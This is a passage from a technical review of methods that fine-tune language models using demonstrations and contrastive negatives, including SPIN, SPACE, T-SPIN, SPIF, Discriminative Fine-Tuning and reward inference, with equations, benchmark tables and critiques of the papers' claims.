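SPIN and SFT differ by less than 0.2 points on every model. SPIN did better on GSM8K, scoring 86.31% against SFT's 85.67% with Qwen3-4B and 39.13% against 36.94% with Mistral-7B. For a team choosing between the two on general ability, these results justify tuning SFT settings first. None of these tests measures which method gives answers that people prefer.

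### SPACE: scoring each answer separately

SPIN also tends to deteriorate after a few rounds. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran it for five rounds on Mistral-7B, starting from the base model, and averaged its scores on ten tests. The average rose from 48.42 to 49.33 in the third round and then fell to 48.57. The GSM8K score moved between 32.85% and 40.26% from one round to the next.

One proposed explanation is that the demonstrations' advantage over the model's own samples vanishes. As the model improves, its samples come to resemble the demonstrations. If a sample is identical to its demonstration, the two terms in SPIN's loss cancel and the loss is log 2 (about 0.693) for every model, so every model is optimal on that pair.

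This is true when the two answers are identical, but a model that has learned the right distribution would still answer most open-ended prompts differently from the demonstrations. By the convexity argument above, the average loss would then have a single minimum at the current model. The instability more likely comes from noise. Even at the optimum, training on a pair of different answers raises the probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the model's own answer, and these changes cancel only on average. With one demonstration and one sample per prompt, they may be far from cancelling.

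Wang, Chen and colleagues also observed the "both down" problem from the opening DPO example. During SPIN's first round, the implicit reward fell for both demonstrations and samples, but more slowly for demonstrations.

Their method, SPACE (Self-Play via Noise Contrastive Estimation), classifies one answer at a time. Suppose a pool contains $\mu$ samples for every demonstration. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer from the pool is a demonstration is

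$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{data}}+\mu\,\pi_t}=\frac{1}{1+\mu e^{-r}}, \qquad r=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_t}.$$

SPACE replaces the unknown $p_{\text{data}}$ with $\pi_\theta$ and trains the model to classify the pool correctly. With $\mu=1$, the value in the main experiments, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)+\log\sigma\left(-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

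The demonstration and the sample now have separate terms, so a fall in one cannot make up for a fall in the other.

| State of the model | Log-ratio, demonstration | Log-ratio, sample | SPIN loss ($\lambda=1$) | SPACE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Demonstration up, sample down | +1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.627 |
| Both down | −3 | −5 | 0.127 | 3.055 |

On Mistral-7B, SPACE's average score rose in every round, from 48.42 to 52.43 after the fifth. GSM8K reached 46.02%, and IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, rose from 23.63% to 35.90%. The reward of the demonstrations also rose, as intended. Self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, two other preference losses that depend on the gap, gained less than a point, which is consistent with the argument against such losses.

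Some of SPACE's stability could also come from its ideal update, which reaches $p_{\text{data}}$ in one round, as SPIN's does with $\lambda=1$. If the SPIN baseline used the usual $\lambda=0.1$, SPACE removed the overshoot shown earlier as well as separating the terms. Running SPIN with $\lambda=1$ would show how much of the benefit comes from the separation.

Using more samples per demonstration raised scores in the early rounds but did not improve the final result. With three samples per demonstration, the model scored 51.25 after the first round instead of 50.18, but both settings scored 51.83 by the third round. The extra samples also increased the time per round from about 4 hours to more than 11 on eight H100 processors.

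Other fixes change the model-generated answers used as negatives. According to Wang, Chen and colleagues, Alami and colleagues (2024) draw the negatives from a mixture of earlier versions of the model, so that one bad round has less influence, and Yang and colleagues (2025) filter the samples before training on them.

### T-SPIN: an older sample and no reference model

Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that SPIN trains a model with a reward based on an answer's probability relative to the previous round's model, whereas generation depends on the probability alone. In their second round of SPIN, nearly half of the demonstrations had a higher reward but a lower probability than the samples they were paired with.

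T-SPIN (Triplet-based Self-Play Fine-Tuning) removes the reference model. In the opponent's objective, it replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, weighted by $\alpha$. The solution is then $\pi\propto\exp(f/\alpha)$, so the score of an answer becomes $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$, with nothing to divide by. T-SPIN also adds a third answer, $y_0$, which the initial model writes once before training begins:

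$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big].$$

All probabilities are conditional on the prompt, and $\beta$ here is the weight of the second term. That term ranks the latest sample above the initial model's answer, which should maintain a training signal once the latest samples resemble the demonstrations. Wang, Sun and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, but use $\beta=0$ in the first round, when both samples come from the same model.

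| Average of ten tests | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the older sample | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

T-SPIN used a quarter of the demonstrations and finished 1.5 points above SFT trained on all 200,000. About four-fifths of that lead comes from IFEval, where T-SPIN scored 31.08% and SFT 19.31%. SFT did better on GSM8K, scoring 42.25% to T-SPIN's 40.67%. The starting checkpoint had scored only 2.76% on IFEval, far below the 23.63% that Wang, Chen and colleagues report for untuned Mistral-7B. The checkpoint probably handled the test's format badly, so some of the gain may again come from fixing that problem.

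Removing the reference model has drawbacks that these averages do not measure. A reference model corrects for the low probabilities of long answers. If the demonstration is the polite reply from the DPO example, with a log-probability of −42, and the model's sample is the curt one, at −38, T-SPIN treats the pair as badly misranked before any training. It gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.98, compared with 0.50 under SPIN. Pairs with long demonstrations therefore tend to dominate training.

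The optimum changes too. Without the small second term, the ideal update is $\pi_{t+1}\propto(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$, a model that gives answer A 20% of the time, against 60% in the data, would move to 86% after one update and back to 20% after the next. Entropy would pull a model that already matched the data towards giving all answers equal probability, whereas SPIN's KL penalty pulls towards the previous model. As with SPIN's small $\lambda$, short training runs at a low learning rate must be preventing these shifts.

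The second term in T-SPIN adds another preference label that no one has checked. It assumes that each round's model writes better answers than the initial model, so if a round makes the model worse, the next round reinforces the decline. A team using T-SPIN should compare each new version with the initial model before continuing.

### SPIF and adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues place all these methods in an older framework, adversarial imitation learning, which researchers have used to train robots from demonstrations. Copying demonstrations directly, as SFT does, goes by the name of behavioural cloning in that field. Adversarial imitation instead sets a reward against a policy:

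$$\max_r\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\psi(r).$$

Training can be described as a game between a reward and a policy. The reward is chosen to be high on demonstrations and low on the policy's answers, while the policy is trained to earn a high reward. The penalty $\psi$ restricts the reward. Training reduces a distance between the policy and the data, and the choice of penalty and loss determines which distance. For SPIN, it is total variation with a linear loss and the KL divergence, which SFT also minimises, with the logistic loss. Methods that infer a separate reward model from demonstrations start from the same game.

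The framework reveals a weakness in SPIN, which places no limit on the reward. The ideal reward is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$, so an answer that is a million times as likely under the data as under the model gets a reward of 13.8, and the reward keeps growing as the model's probability approaches zero. As a result, a few odd demonstrations can have a large influence on training.

SPIF (Self-Play Imitation Finetuning) penalises the square of the reward, averaged equally over demonstrations and samples. Training then reduces a form of $\chi^2$ divergence between the data and an equal mixture of the data and the model, and the ideal reward becomes

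$$r^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\pi_t(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\pi_t(y\mid x)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In the two-answer example, with $c=2$, answer A has a reward of 0.25 and answer B −0.17. For the answer that is a million times as likely under the data, the reward is just under 0.5.

In practice, SPIF fits the implicit reward $r_\theta=\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ to fixed targets by least squares:

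$$L_{\text{SPIF}}(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[(r_\theta(x,y)-\tfrac1c)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[(r_\theta(x,y')+\tfrac1c)^2\big].$$

SPIF also penalises the squared log-ratio to keep the model close to the one from the previous round. It gives demonstrations and samples separate terms, as SPACE does, which discourages the probabilities of both from falling together. SPIF also penalises rewards that go past their targets, which SPACE does not.

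SPIF had the best average on all three models in the table above, beating SFT by 0.7 to 1.8 points. On GSM8K it scored 88.55% with Qwen3-4B and 40.44% with Mistral-7B, both about three points above SFT. Targets of ±0.5 worked better than ±2 or ±0.125. Without the further penalty, the Qwen3-4B average fell from 66.67 to 66.04, mostly because of a lower HellaSwag score.

The theory behind these gains is less certain than the gains. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that the game approaches its equilibrium at a rate that improves when the reward has a small range, but the proof covers the average of the models from all rounds, whereas a team would use only the last one. They also show that SPIF's rewards stay much smaller than SPIN's during training. But their SPIF runs use $\lambda=0.001$, and SPIN's recommended setting is 0.1, so the same change in an answer's probability produces a reward 100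 times smaller under SPIF.

A small reward can also produce a large step. With $\lambda=0.001$, the closed form multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 0.25 by $e^{250}$ before normalising. Training stability must therefore depend heavily on the further penalty and the learning rate.

Under SPIN, the size of the gradient fell from nearly 10,000 to about 0.0001, while under SPIF it stayed between roughly 10 and 100. The drop under SPIN suggests that the model soon learned to separate demonstrations from samples almost perfectly and then had little left to learn in that round.

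A model can perfectly separate demonstrations from its own samples using differences unrelated to quality. In these experiments, the samples stopped at 256 tokens, and a reply that breaks off mid-sentence is easy to tell from a finished demonstration. Teams using any of these methods should let samples finish and check that they match the demonstrations in format and typical length.

### When the demonstrations are no better

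Every method in this family treats the demonstration as the better answer, but Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that for a nontrivial subset of prompts it is no better than the model's answer, or is partly worse. On those prompts, SPIN trains the model away from its own good answers. In the earlier example, the experts answer well 70% of the time. If the model already does so 80% of the time, SPIN's ideal update with $\lambda=2$ lowers its share of good answers to 75% after one round and 73% after two. With $\lambda=0.1$, the share would drop to 2% in a single round.

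This problem grows as models improve and datasets age. UltraChat dates from 2023, and a current open model may write better answers than it contains. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SPIF added 3.4 points to Qwen3-4B but only 1.1 to Qwen3-14B. This is consistent with UltraChat being less useful to a stronger model, though higher scores also leave less room for improvement. Before training, a team can have someone compare a few dozen demonstrations with the model's own answers without knowing which is which. If the demonstrations are not clearly better, self-play has no useful training signal.

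Imitation limits these methods even when they win. SPIN and SPACE have the same optimum as SFT, so they share its main fault, which is that a perfectly trained model copies its experts' mistakes. The negatives do not help at that point, because the model gives bad answers exactly as often as the experts do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits what SPIN can achieve. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B and found that scores levelled off after the third, as they would expect from a method that imitates.

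The ceiling applies to the whole distribution of answers, so a model can still outscore its demonstrators on a particular test, for instance by overshooting in a helpful direction. But the loss doesn't distinguish helpful overshoots from harmful ones. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the target distribution change during training. A team could do this by replacing a demonstration whenever the model writes something better, but a person or a model would have to judge which answer is better.

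## Contrasting good and bad answers in a single stage

SPIN usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT. Discriminative Fine-Tuning also contrasts demonstrations with sampled answers, but it trains a pre-trained model directly, in one run. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an alternative to the two-stage pipeline.

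They motivate it by asking which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. The right and wrong answers differ only in the last token, which is "9" in the right answer and "11" in the wrong one. SFT raises the probability of "9", but "11" may still be likely afterwards. They conclude that SFT overlooks bad answers.

The example doesn't quite support this, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of the other. Suppose the model gives "9" a probability of 0.3 and "11" a probability of 0.6. SFT then pushes the logit of "9" up with a strength of 0.7 and the logit of "11" down with a strength of 0.6, so the wrong answer already receives most of the downward push. "11" stays likely only if training stops too soon or the model fails to generalize to other numbers.

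### A classifier over all possible answers

An image classifier learns to score the right label above all the others. Guo and colleagues treat every possible text as a label. If $s_\theta(y,x)$ is the model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that the classifier picks $y$ is

$$P_d(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s_\theta(y,x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(s_\theta(y',x)/\tau\big)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in score matters. Training maximises this probability for the demonstrations, which means minimising

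$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[-s_\theta(y,x)+\tau\log\sum_{y'}\exp\big(s_\theta(y',x)/\tau\big)\Big].$$

The first term raises the demonstration's score, and the second penalises high scores for any text. The main version of the method uses the log-likelihood, $s_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, as the score. A version that needs less compute divides this by the number of tokens in the answer.

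### At a temperature of 1, the penalty vanishes

With the log-likelihood as the score, the sum in the penalty becomes $\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau=1$ the sum is the total probability of all answers, which is 1 for every model. Its logarithm is zero, so the penalty disappears and only the SFT loss remains. Guo and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and chose 1.0 in both experiments.

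At other temperatures, the loss is lowest when $P_d$ matches the data. Since $P_d$ is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1/\tau}$, the ideal model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{\tau}.$$

In the earlier example, where experts answer well 70% of the time, the ideal model gives the good answer 66% of the time at $\tau=0.8$, 70% at $\tau=1$ and 84% at $\tau=2$. The temperatures below 1 that Guo and colleagues tried therefore make the ideal model slightly worse than the ideal model under SFT. Temperatures above 1 would favour the more common answer, whether good or bad.

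Guo and colleagues' own objective reduces to SFT, so SFT doesn't overlook bad answers in the sense they suggest. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) suggests a more precise criticism, which is that ordinary SFT gives every alternative to the demonstrated token a target of zero, whether it is a harmless synonym or a serious error. The paper describes SFT as choosing, for each token, how much probability to give the demonstrated token and how to divide the rest among the alternatives. TARGET-SFT, which sets these targets explicitly, came out ahead in all ten combinations of reasoning dataset and model in the paper.

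Any advantage of Discriminative Fine-Tuning over SFT at $\tau=1$ must therefore come from the way it estimates the penalty, or from the training settings.

### How the algorithm estimates the penalty

No one can sum over every possible text, so the algorithm estimates the sum from samples. Some texts turn up in the samples more often than others, and dividing each term by the probability of sampling it corrects for this. The correction is called importance weighting. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model and $\bar x$ the prompt with an added instruction. At $\tau=1$, a sampled answer $y'$ has the weight

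$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid\bar x)}.$$

Training on general instructions then works as follows:

1. Before training, sample answers to every prompt from the base model, with the system prompt "You are an unhelpful assistant." Generate enough to use $B$ new ones per prompt in each epoch.
2. For each demonstration in a batch, take $B$ of its unused samples as negatives and calculate their average weight $\bar w$.
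3. Update a running estimate for that prompt, $u\leftarrow(1-\gamma)u+\gamma\bar w$, which starts at 1.
4. Raise the log-probability of the demonstration with a weight of 1, and lower that of each negative with a weight of $w/(uB)$.

The samples stay fixed, so a team can generate them all in advance. The algorithm stores the logarithm of $u$ because the probabilities of whole answers can be too small for a computer to represent.

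If the estimate were exact, $u$ would always equal 1 and the push on the negatives would average to zero. But a negative that has lost 10 units of log-probability since the start of training has a weight of only about 0.00005. The true average stays at 1 only because a few rare answers have very large weights, and two samples per prompt will almost never include one. As training proceeds, the measured average therefore tends to fall well below 1, and the algorithm lowers the probability of answers typical of the base model.

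The samples also depart from the formula because Guo and colleagues drew them at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the base model's most likely answers, while the weights divide by the base model's ordinary probabilities. Sampling also stopped at 320 tokens, so unfinished replies may again make negatives easy for the model to recognise.

### What the moving average does

Guo and colleagues found that the running estimate was essential. With $\gamma$ between 0.80 and 0.95, the model's average over seven tests was between 62.5 and 62.8. With $\gamma=1$, which uses only the latest samples, the average fell to 52.45 and accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 48.22% to 22.14%.

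They attribute the benefit to a more accurate gradient. But this experiment lasted two epochs, and two visits to each prompt leave very little to average. The starting value of 1 probably matters more. On the first visit to a prompt, it keeps $u$ at or above $1-\gamma$, so the push on the negatives weakens as they become unlikely. The table shows the total weight on the negatives at that visit, compared with a weight of 1 on the demonstration.

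| Average weight $\bar w$ of the negatives | Total push with $\gamma=0.85$ | Total push with $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 1 |

With $\gamma=1$, training keeps pushing the negatives down just as hard after they have become extremely unlikely, which can damage the model's other abilities. With $\gamma=0.85$, the method contrasts answers early on and then gradually turns into SFT. A run with $u$ fixed at 1, its exact value at $\tau=1$, would show whether the moving average contributes anything else.

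### The cheaper version

The main version keeps the base model in memory to calculate $\pi_0(y'\mid\bar x)$ at every step. The cheaper version drops these probabilities and scores answers by their average log-probability per token. Its loss for one demonstration with $m$ samples is

$$\tau\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\exp\frac{s_\theta(y'_k,x)-s_\theta(y,x)}{\tau}\right).$$

Guo and colleagues argue that a model's samples have similar average log-probabilities, so leaving out the importance weights should change little. On four A100 processors, the version without the weights trained in 7.27 hours and the main version in 9.21. Both needed another 1.33 hours to generate the samples. A team could avoid some of the main version's extra computation by calculating the base model's probabilities once and storing them, as PriFT does with its token weights.

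The lower-compute version does not reduce to SFT at any temperature, because exponentiated per-token scores do not sum to one. Their sum over all texts would be infinite, since each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts while their average scores need not fall. The sampled answers therefore define the objective here rather than approximate another one. The loss also has no lower limit, because it keeps falling as the negatives become less likely. The running estimate again slows this process.

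### Which negative gets the strongest push

Suppose the version that needs less compute has two negatives with average log-probabilities $s$ of −0.6 and −1.2, and $\tau=0.3$. Each receives a push proportional to $\exp(s/\tau)$. The scores differ by 0.6, and $0.6/0.3=2$, so the more likely negative receives $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much push as the other, or 88% of the total. At $\tau=0.1$ it would receive 99.8%.

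This concentrates training on the mistakes the model is most likely to make. Guo and colleagues say that averaging a separate preference loss over the negatives lacks this property. That is true of a linear loss, but the logistic loss in DPO and SPIN also gives more weight to a negative with a higher score. If the demonstration scores −0.9 in this example, an averaged logistic loss at the same scale gives the more likely negative 73% of the push. The losses differ more clearly in their total push, which shrinks under the logistic loss once the demonstration scores well above the negatives but stays the same under the log-sum-exp loss, apart from the effect of $u$.

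In the main version, the shares depend on the importance weights, so the bad answer that training has suppressed least receives the largest push. Two bad answers whose log-probabilities have changed by −1 and −3 since training began also receive 88% and 12% of the push, whatever their current probabilities.

### Results in mathematics

MetaMathQA contains 395,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table compares Mistral-7B models trained on it.

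| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (MetaMath-Mistral-7B) | 77.7% | 28.2% |
| Discriminative Fine-Tuning | 79.15% | 28.34% |
| Cheaper version | 78.77% | 28.62% |

These gains are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The difference on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, is well within the noise. Nobody checked whether the negative answers were actually wrong. A base model solves some of these problems, and training then lowers the probability of a correct answer just because the model wrote it.

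### Results on general instructions

In the second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts and their winning answers. They discarded the losing answers, but the choice of winners still carries preference information. Every contrastive method in the table started from the base model and used the same sampled negatives, two per prompt at each step. KTO labels single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, and DPO-p penalises a fall in the demonstration's probability.

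| Method | SFT term in the loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | 50.04 | 45.26 | 49.72 | 61.79 |
| SPIN | No | 49.91 | 46.02 | 23.11 | 57.80 |
| SimPO | No | 52.08 | 2.58 | 18.85 | 51.40 |
| DPO-p | No | 48.66 | 40.48 | 25.32 | 57.33 |
| KTO | No | 49.32 | 43.97 | 38.08 | 59.53 |
| SimPO with SFT | Yes | 49.59 | 42.53 | 43.62 | 60.13 |
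| ORPO | Yes | 48.26 | 45.41 | 53.41 | 61.97 |
| Discriminative Fine-Tuning | Yes | 52.23 | 48.22 | 51.20 | 62.84 |
| Cheaper version | Yes, per token | 54.14 | 45.49 | 51.20 | 62.56 |

The methods with an SFT term did better than those without one. Adding the term to SimPO raised its average by almost nine points. During training, SimPO made the demonstrations less likely, while under Discriminative Fine-Tuning their likelihood changed in nearly the same way as under SFT. On AlpacaEval 2, both versions of Discriminative Fine-Tuning also beat SFT, SPIN, KTO and SimPO with or without the SFT term, so their advantage over these methods extends beyond tests with fixed answers.

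Discriminative Fine-Tuning leads SFT by 1.05 points, which is less impressive than its lead over SPIN. The comparison may also have understated SFT's performance, because the highest learning rate Guo and colleagues tried for it was $2\times10^{-6}$, a fifth of LIMA's starting rate. Discriminative Fine-Tuning did best at that same upper limit, so a higher rate might have helped either method.

The main version also beat SFT on other models, by 0.4 points on Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 1.9 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Llama model had already been through preference training, so the larger gain is weak evidence of how much demonstrations can improve a base model.

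### Why SPIN fell behind

Nearly all of SPIN's four-point deficit comes from IFEval. On the other six tests it averaged 63.6, against 63.8 for SFT. IFEval was the only test that used a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. A base model can do reasonably well on the other tests without learning to act as an assistant.

SPIN's loss does little to teach this. Suppose the base model gives a long demonstration a log-probability of −400. With a scale of 0.1, training can lower the negative's log-probability by 50 without changing the demonstration's. The gradient weight is then $\sigma(-5)$, or less than 1%, so learning on that pair almost stops. SFT would keep raising the demonstration's probability.

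Two other experiments are consistent with this explanation. When Wang, Chen and colleagues ran SPIN from base Mistral-7B, the model's IFEval score stayed between 21.9% and 25.7% for five rounds, compared with 23.6% before training. Wang, Sun and colleagues started SPIN from an SFT checkpoint and raised its score from 2.8% to 22.9%, which is no better than the base model's score before training.

The source of the negatives matters too. Guo and colleagues also ran SFT first and then DPO, with the demonstrations as winners and the same base-model samples as losers. The average score was 58.57, still below SFT alone. GSM8K fell to 30.71% and IFEval to 26.43%, although TruthfulQA rose to 62.22%. After SFT, the model would seldom have written those samples, so it had little to learn from rejecting them. SPIN normally generates new negatives each round, and Wang, Chen and colleagues found that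 SPACE benefits from this too. The SPIN baseline in the table ran for only one round and used negatives from an "unhelpful" prompt, so it is a limited test of SPIN as its developers use it.

### Choosing the negatives

Guo and colleagues varied the negatives in the main version one setting at a time. Plain SFT scored 61.79 on the same tests.

| Negatives | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|
| Main setting: two per step, "unhelpful" prompt, sampling temperature 0.7 | 62.84 |
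| One per step | 62.33 |
| Four per step | 62.47 |
| No chat template or system prompt | 62.34 |
| Chat template, no system prompt | 62.44 |
| Chat template, system prompt asking for truthful answers | 62.35 |
| Sampling temperature 0 | 62.15 |
| Sampling temperature 0.3 | 62.37 |
| Sampling temperature 1.0 | 62.69 |

Every setting beats SFT, which is some evidence that the gain is real. But the lead varies from about 0.4 to 1.05 points, and the headline result comes from the setting that scored best on the same seven tests. The gain in practice is probably nearer the middle of that range. Guo and colleagues suspect that using four negatives led to overfitting, because four worked better than two on the much larger MetaMathQA dataset.

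The "unhelpful" prompt is an easy way to make a sample more likely to be worse than its demonstration. It also reflects the developers' judgement of what bad answers look like. If the model responds to it by being rude or refusing to answer, training mostly suppresses rudeness and refusals and may leave subtler errors uncorrected.

### Negatives that are known to be wrong

Some later methods keep the contrast but check that the negatives are wrong. *From Imitation to Discrimination* (2026) trains models to navigate websites, using a recorded correct sequence of actions for each instruction. After SFT, the models often gave high probability to page elements that resembled the right one. The researchers sampled five outputs per instruction from the SFT model, kept the incorrect ones as negatives, and trained the model with ORPO to prefer the recorded sequence. This needs no preference labels,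 but it works only where a recorded answer can show that another answer is wrong. An open-ended request has many good answers, so one that differs from the demonstration may be just as good.

In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) apply the discriminative approach to reinforcement learning for reasoning models. They analyse GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question, in the case where each answer is either right or wrong. They find that GRPO weights questions unevenly according to difficulty, and they propose a discriminative objective instead. The right-or-wrong labels provide information that demonstrations alone do not contain.

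Adding checked wrong answers to good demonstrations does not always improve training. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) studies models that fill gaps in code and sometimes invent things that do not exist. Frontier models wrote plausible wrong completions, and a panel of judges scored them. SFT on only the correct completions scored within one percentage point of ORPO on exact match, although ORPO trained on both the correct and the wrong completions. The paper attributes this to selecting examples with difficult negatives, which had already put most of the preference information into the SFT data. It also suggests that DPO can encourage a model to write past the end of the gap, while SFT on short, correct completions teaches it where to stop. For tasks like this, a team that has already selected its examples carefully can reasonably try plain SFT before adding a contrastive loss.

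## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Self-play and Discriminative Fine-Tuning contrast demonstrations with sampled answers, but neither produces a reward that a team could use separately from the model. Inverse reinforcement learning can produce one by looking for a reward under which the experts' answers are the best choice. It then trains the model to earn that reward.

### The two-level problem

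Let $r_\phi(x,y)$ be a reward with parameters $\phi$. Zeng and colleagues state the problem as

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The inner problem is to find the best model for a given reward, which is the RLHF objective. The outer problem is to adjust the reward until that model gives the demonstrations a high probability. SFT has the same aim, but here the model can change only through the reward.

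The inner problem has the closed form that DPO uses, so

$$\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_\phi(x).$$

The gradient of $\log Z_\phi$ is the average reward gradient over the model's own answers, divided by $\beta$. The gradient of the whole objective is therefore

$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

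Each step raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of whatever the model currently writes, until the two averages match.

In the earlier example of replies to the professor, suppose a polite reply earns a reward of $w$ and a curt one earns 0, so $w$ is the only parameter. The experts reply politely 70% of the time, the reference model 20% of the time, and $\beta=1$. The gradient is then the experts' share of polite replies minus the current model's share.

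| Reward $w$ for politeness | Model's share of polite replies | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +0.50 |
| 1 | 40% | +0.30 |
| 2 | 65% | +0.05 |
| 2.23 | 70% | 0 |
| 3 | 83% | −0.13 |

At $w=2.23$, the model is polite exactly as often as the experts. SFT could achieve this too, but the reward also applies to prompts without demonstrations. If the reference model answers another prompt politely 40% of the time, training on this reward would raise that to 86%.

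A team can also train on the finished reward with a smaller $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the reward, and would make the model polite 96% of the time on the original prompt. This is one way to get past the ceiling on imitation, but it can also amplify a fault. If the reference model had been polite 80% of the time, fitting the experts would give politeness a reward of −0.54. Halving $\beta$ would then reduce the share of polite replies to 58%, below the experts' 70%.

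### Why many rewards fit the same data

If the reward can give every answer its own value, the best fit is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ can be any number. Like a reward fitted to comparisons, this one gives no absolute measure of quality. It shows only how much more often the experts gave an answer than the reference model would. A different reference model would lead to a different reward for the same demonstrations.

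A more serious problem is that the data may not show which property of an answer the experts cared about. If the polite replies are also the long ones, a bonus of 2.23 for length fits the demonstrations as well as a bonus of 2.23 for politeness. But only the first gives a long, rude reply the bonus, and a model trained on the length reward may well start writing such replies.

The method also assumes that experts choose among all possible answers, which Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation. If no expert thought of an excellent answer, the method treats it as one they rarely chose.

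### Explicit and implicit rewards in practice

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, turned the two-level problem into two algorithms. Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT) uses a separate reward model:

1. Sample an answer to each prompt from the current language model.
2. Update the reward model to raise the demonstration's reward and lower the sample's.
3. Train the language model on the updated reward, with a KL penalty.
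4. Return to step 1.

The experiments went through these steps only once, fitting the reward to the whole dataset and then training the language model on it.

They tested RFT with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. After SFT on the 160,000 preferred replies in HH-RLHF, they kept the 10,000 replies that Beaver-7B, a public reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, scored highest. They then trained the model further on these replies with either SFT or RFT. Beaver-7B scored the RFT model's answers higher than those of both SFT models.

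These demonstrations contain hidden preference labels from the people who compared the replies and from Beaver-7B, which also graded the results. But further SFT used the same 10,000 replies, so the comparison suggests that RFT learned more of those preferences from them.

Li and colleagues also measured the probabilities that models trained only on preferred replies gave to held-out pairs of preferred and rejected replies. SFT gave the rejected replies a higher probability than the preferred ones, much as Hong and colleagues found. Both new algorithms favoured the preferred replies.

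The second algorithm, Implicit Reward-learning Fine-Tune (IRFT), needs no reward model because it substitutes the implicit reward. The gradient, up to a constant factor, becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is zero because the probabilities of all answers sum to one for any parameters. Only the SFT gradient remains. An unrestricted implicit reward can produce any language model, so the two-level problem has the same solution as SFT.

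Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage of their formulation with three equally likely answers, one of which is the only demonstration. SFT moves all the probability to the demonstration. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, with $R/\beta=2$, the two-level problem gives the demonstration 79% and each of the others 11%. The other answers keep some probability because the reward is limited, and IRFT has no such limit.

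IRFT differs from SFT in practice because it reuses its samples for many training steps and applies SPIN's logistic loss. If it samples only once per round, it is the same as SPIN. The table shows how sampling more often affects the average Open LLM Leaderboard score when training starts from Zephyr-7B-sft-full and uses 50,000 UltraChat examples.

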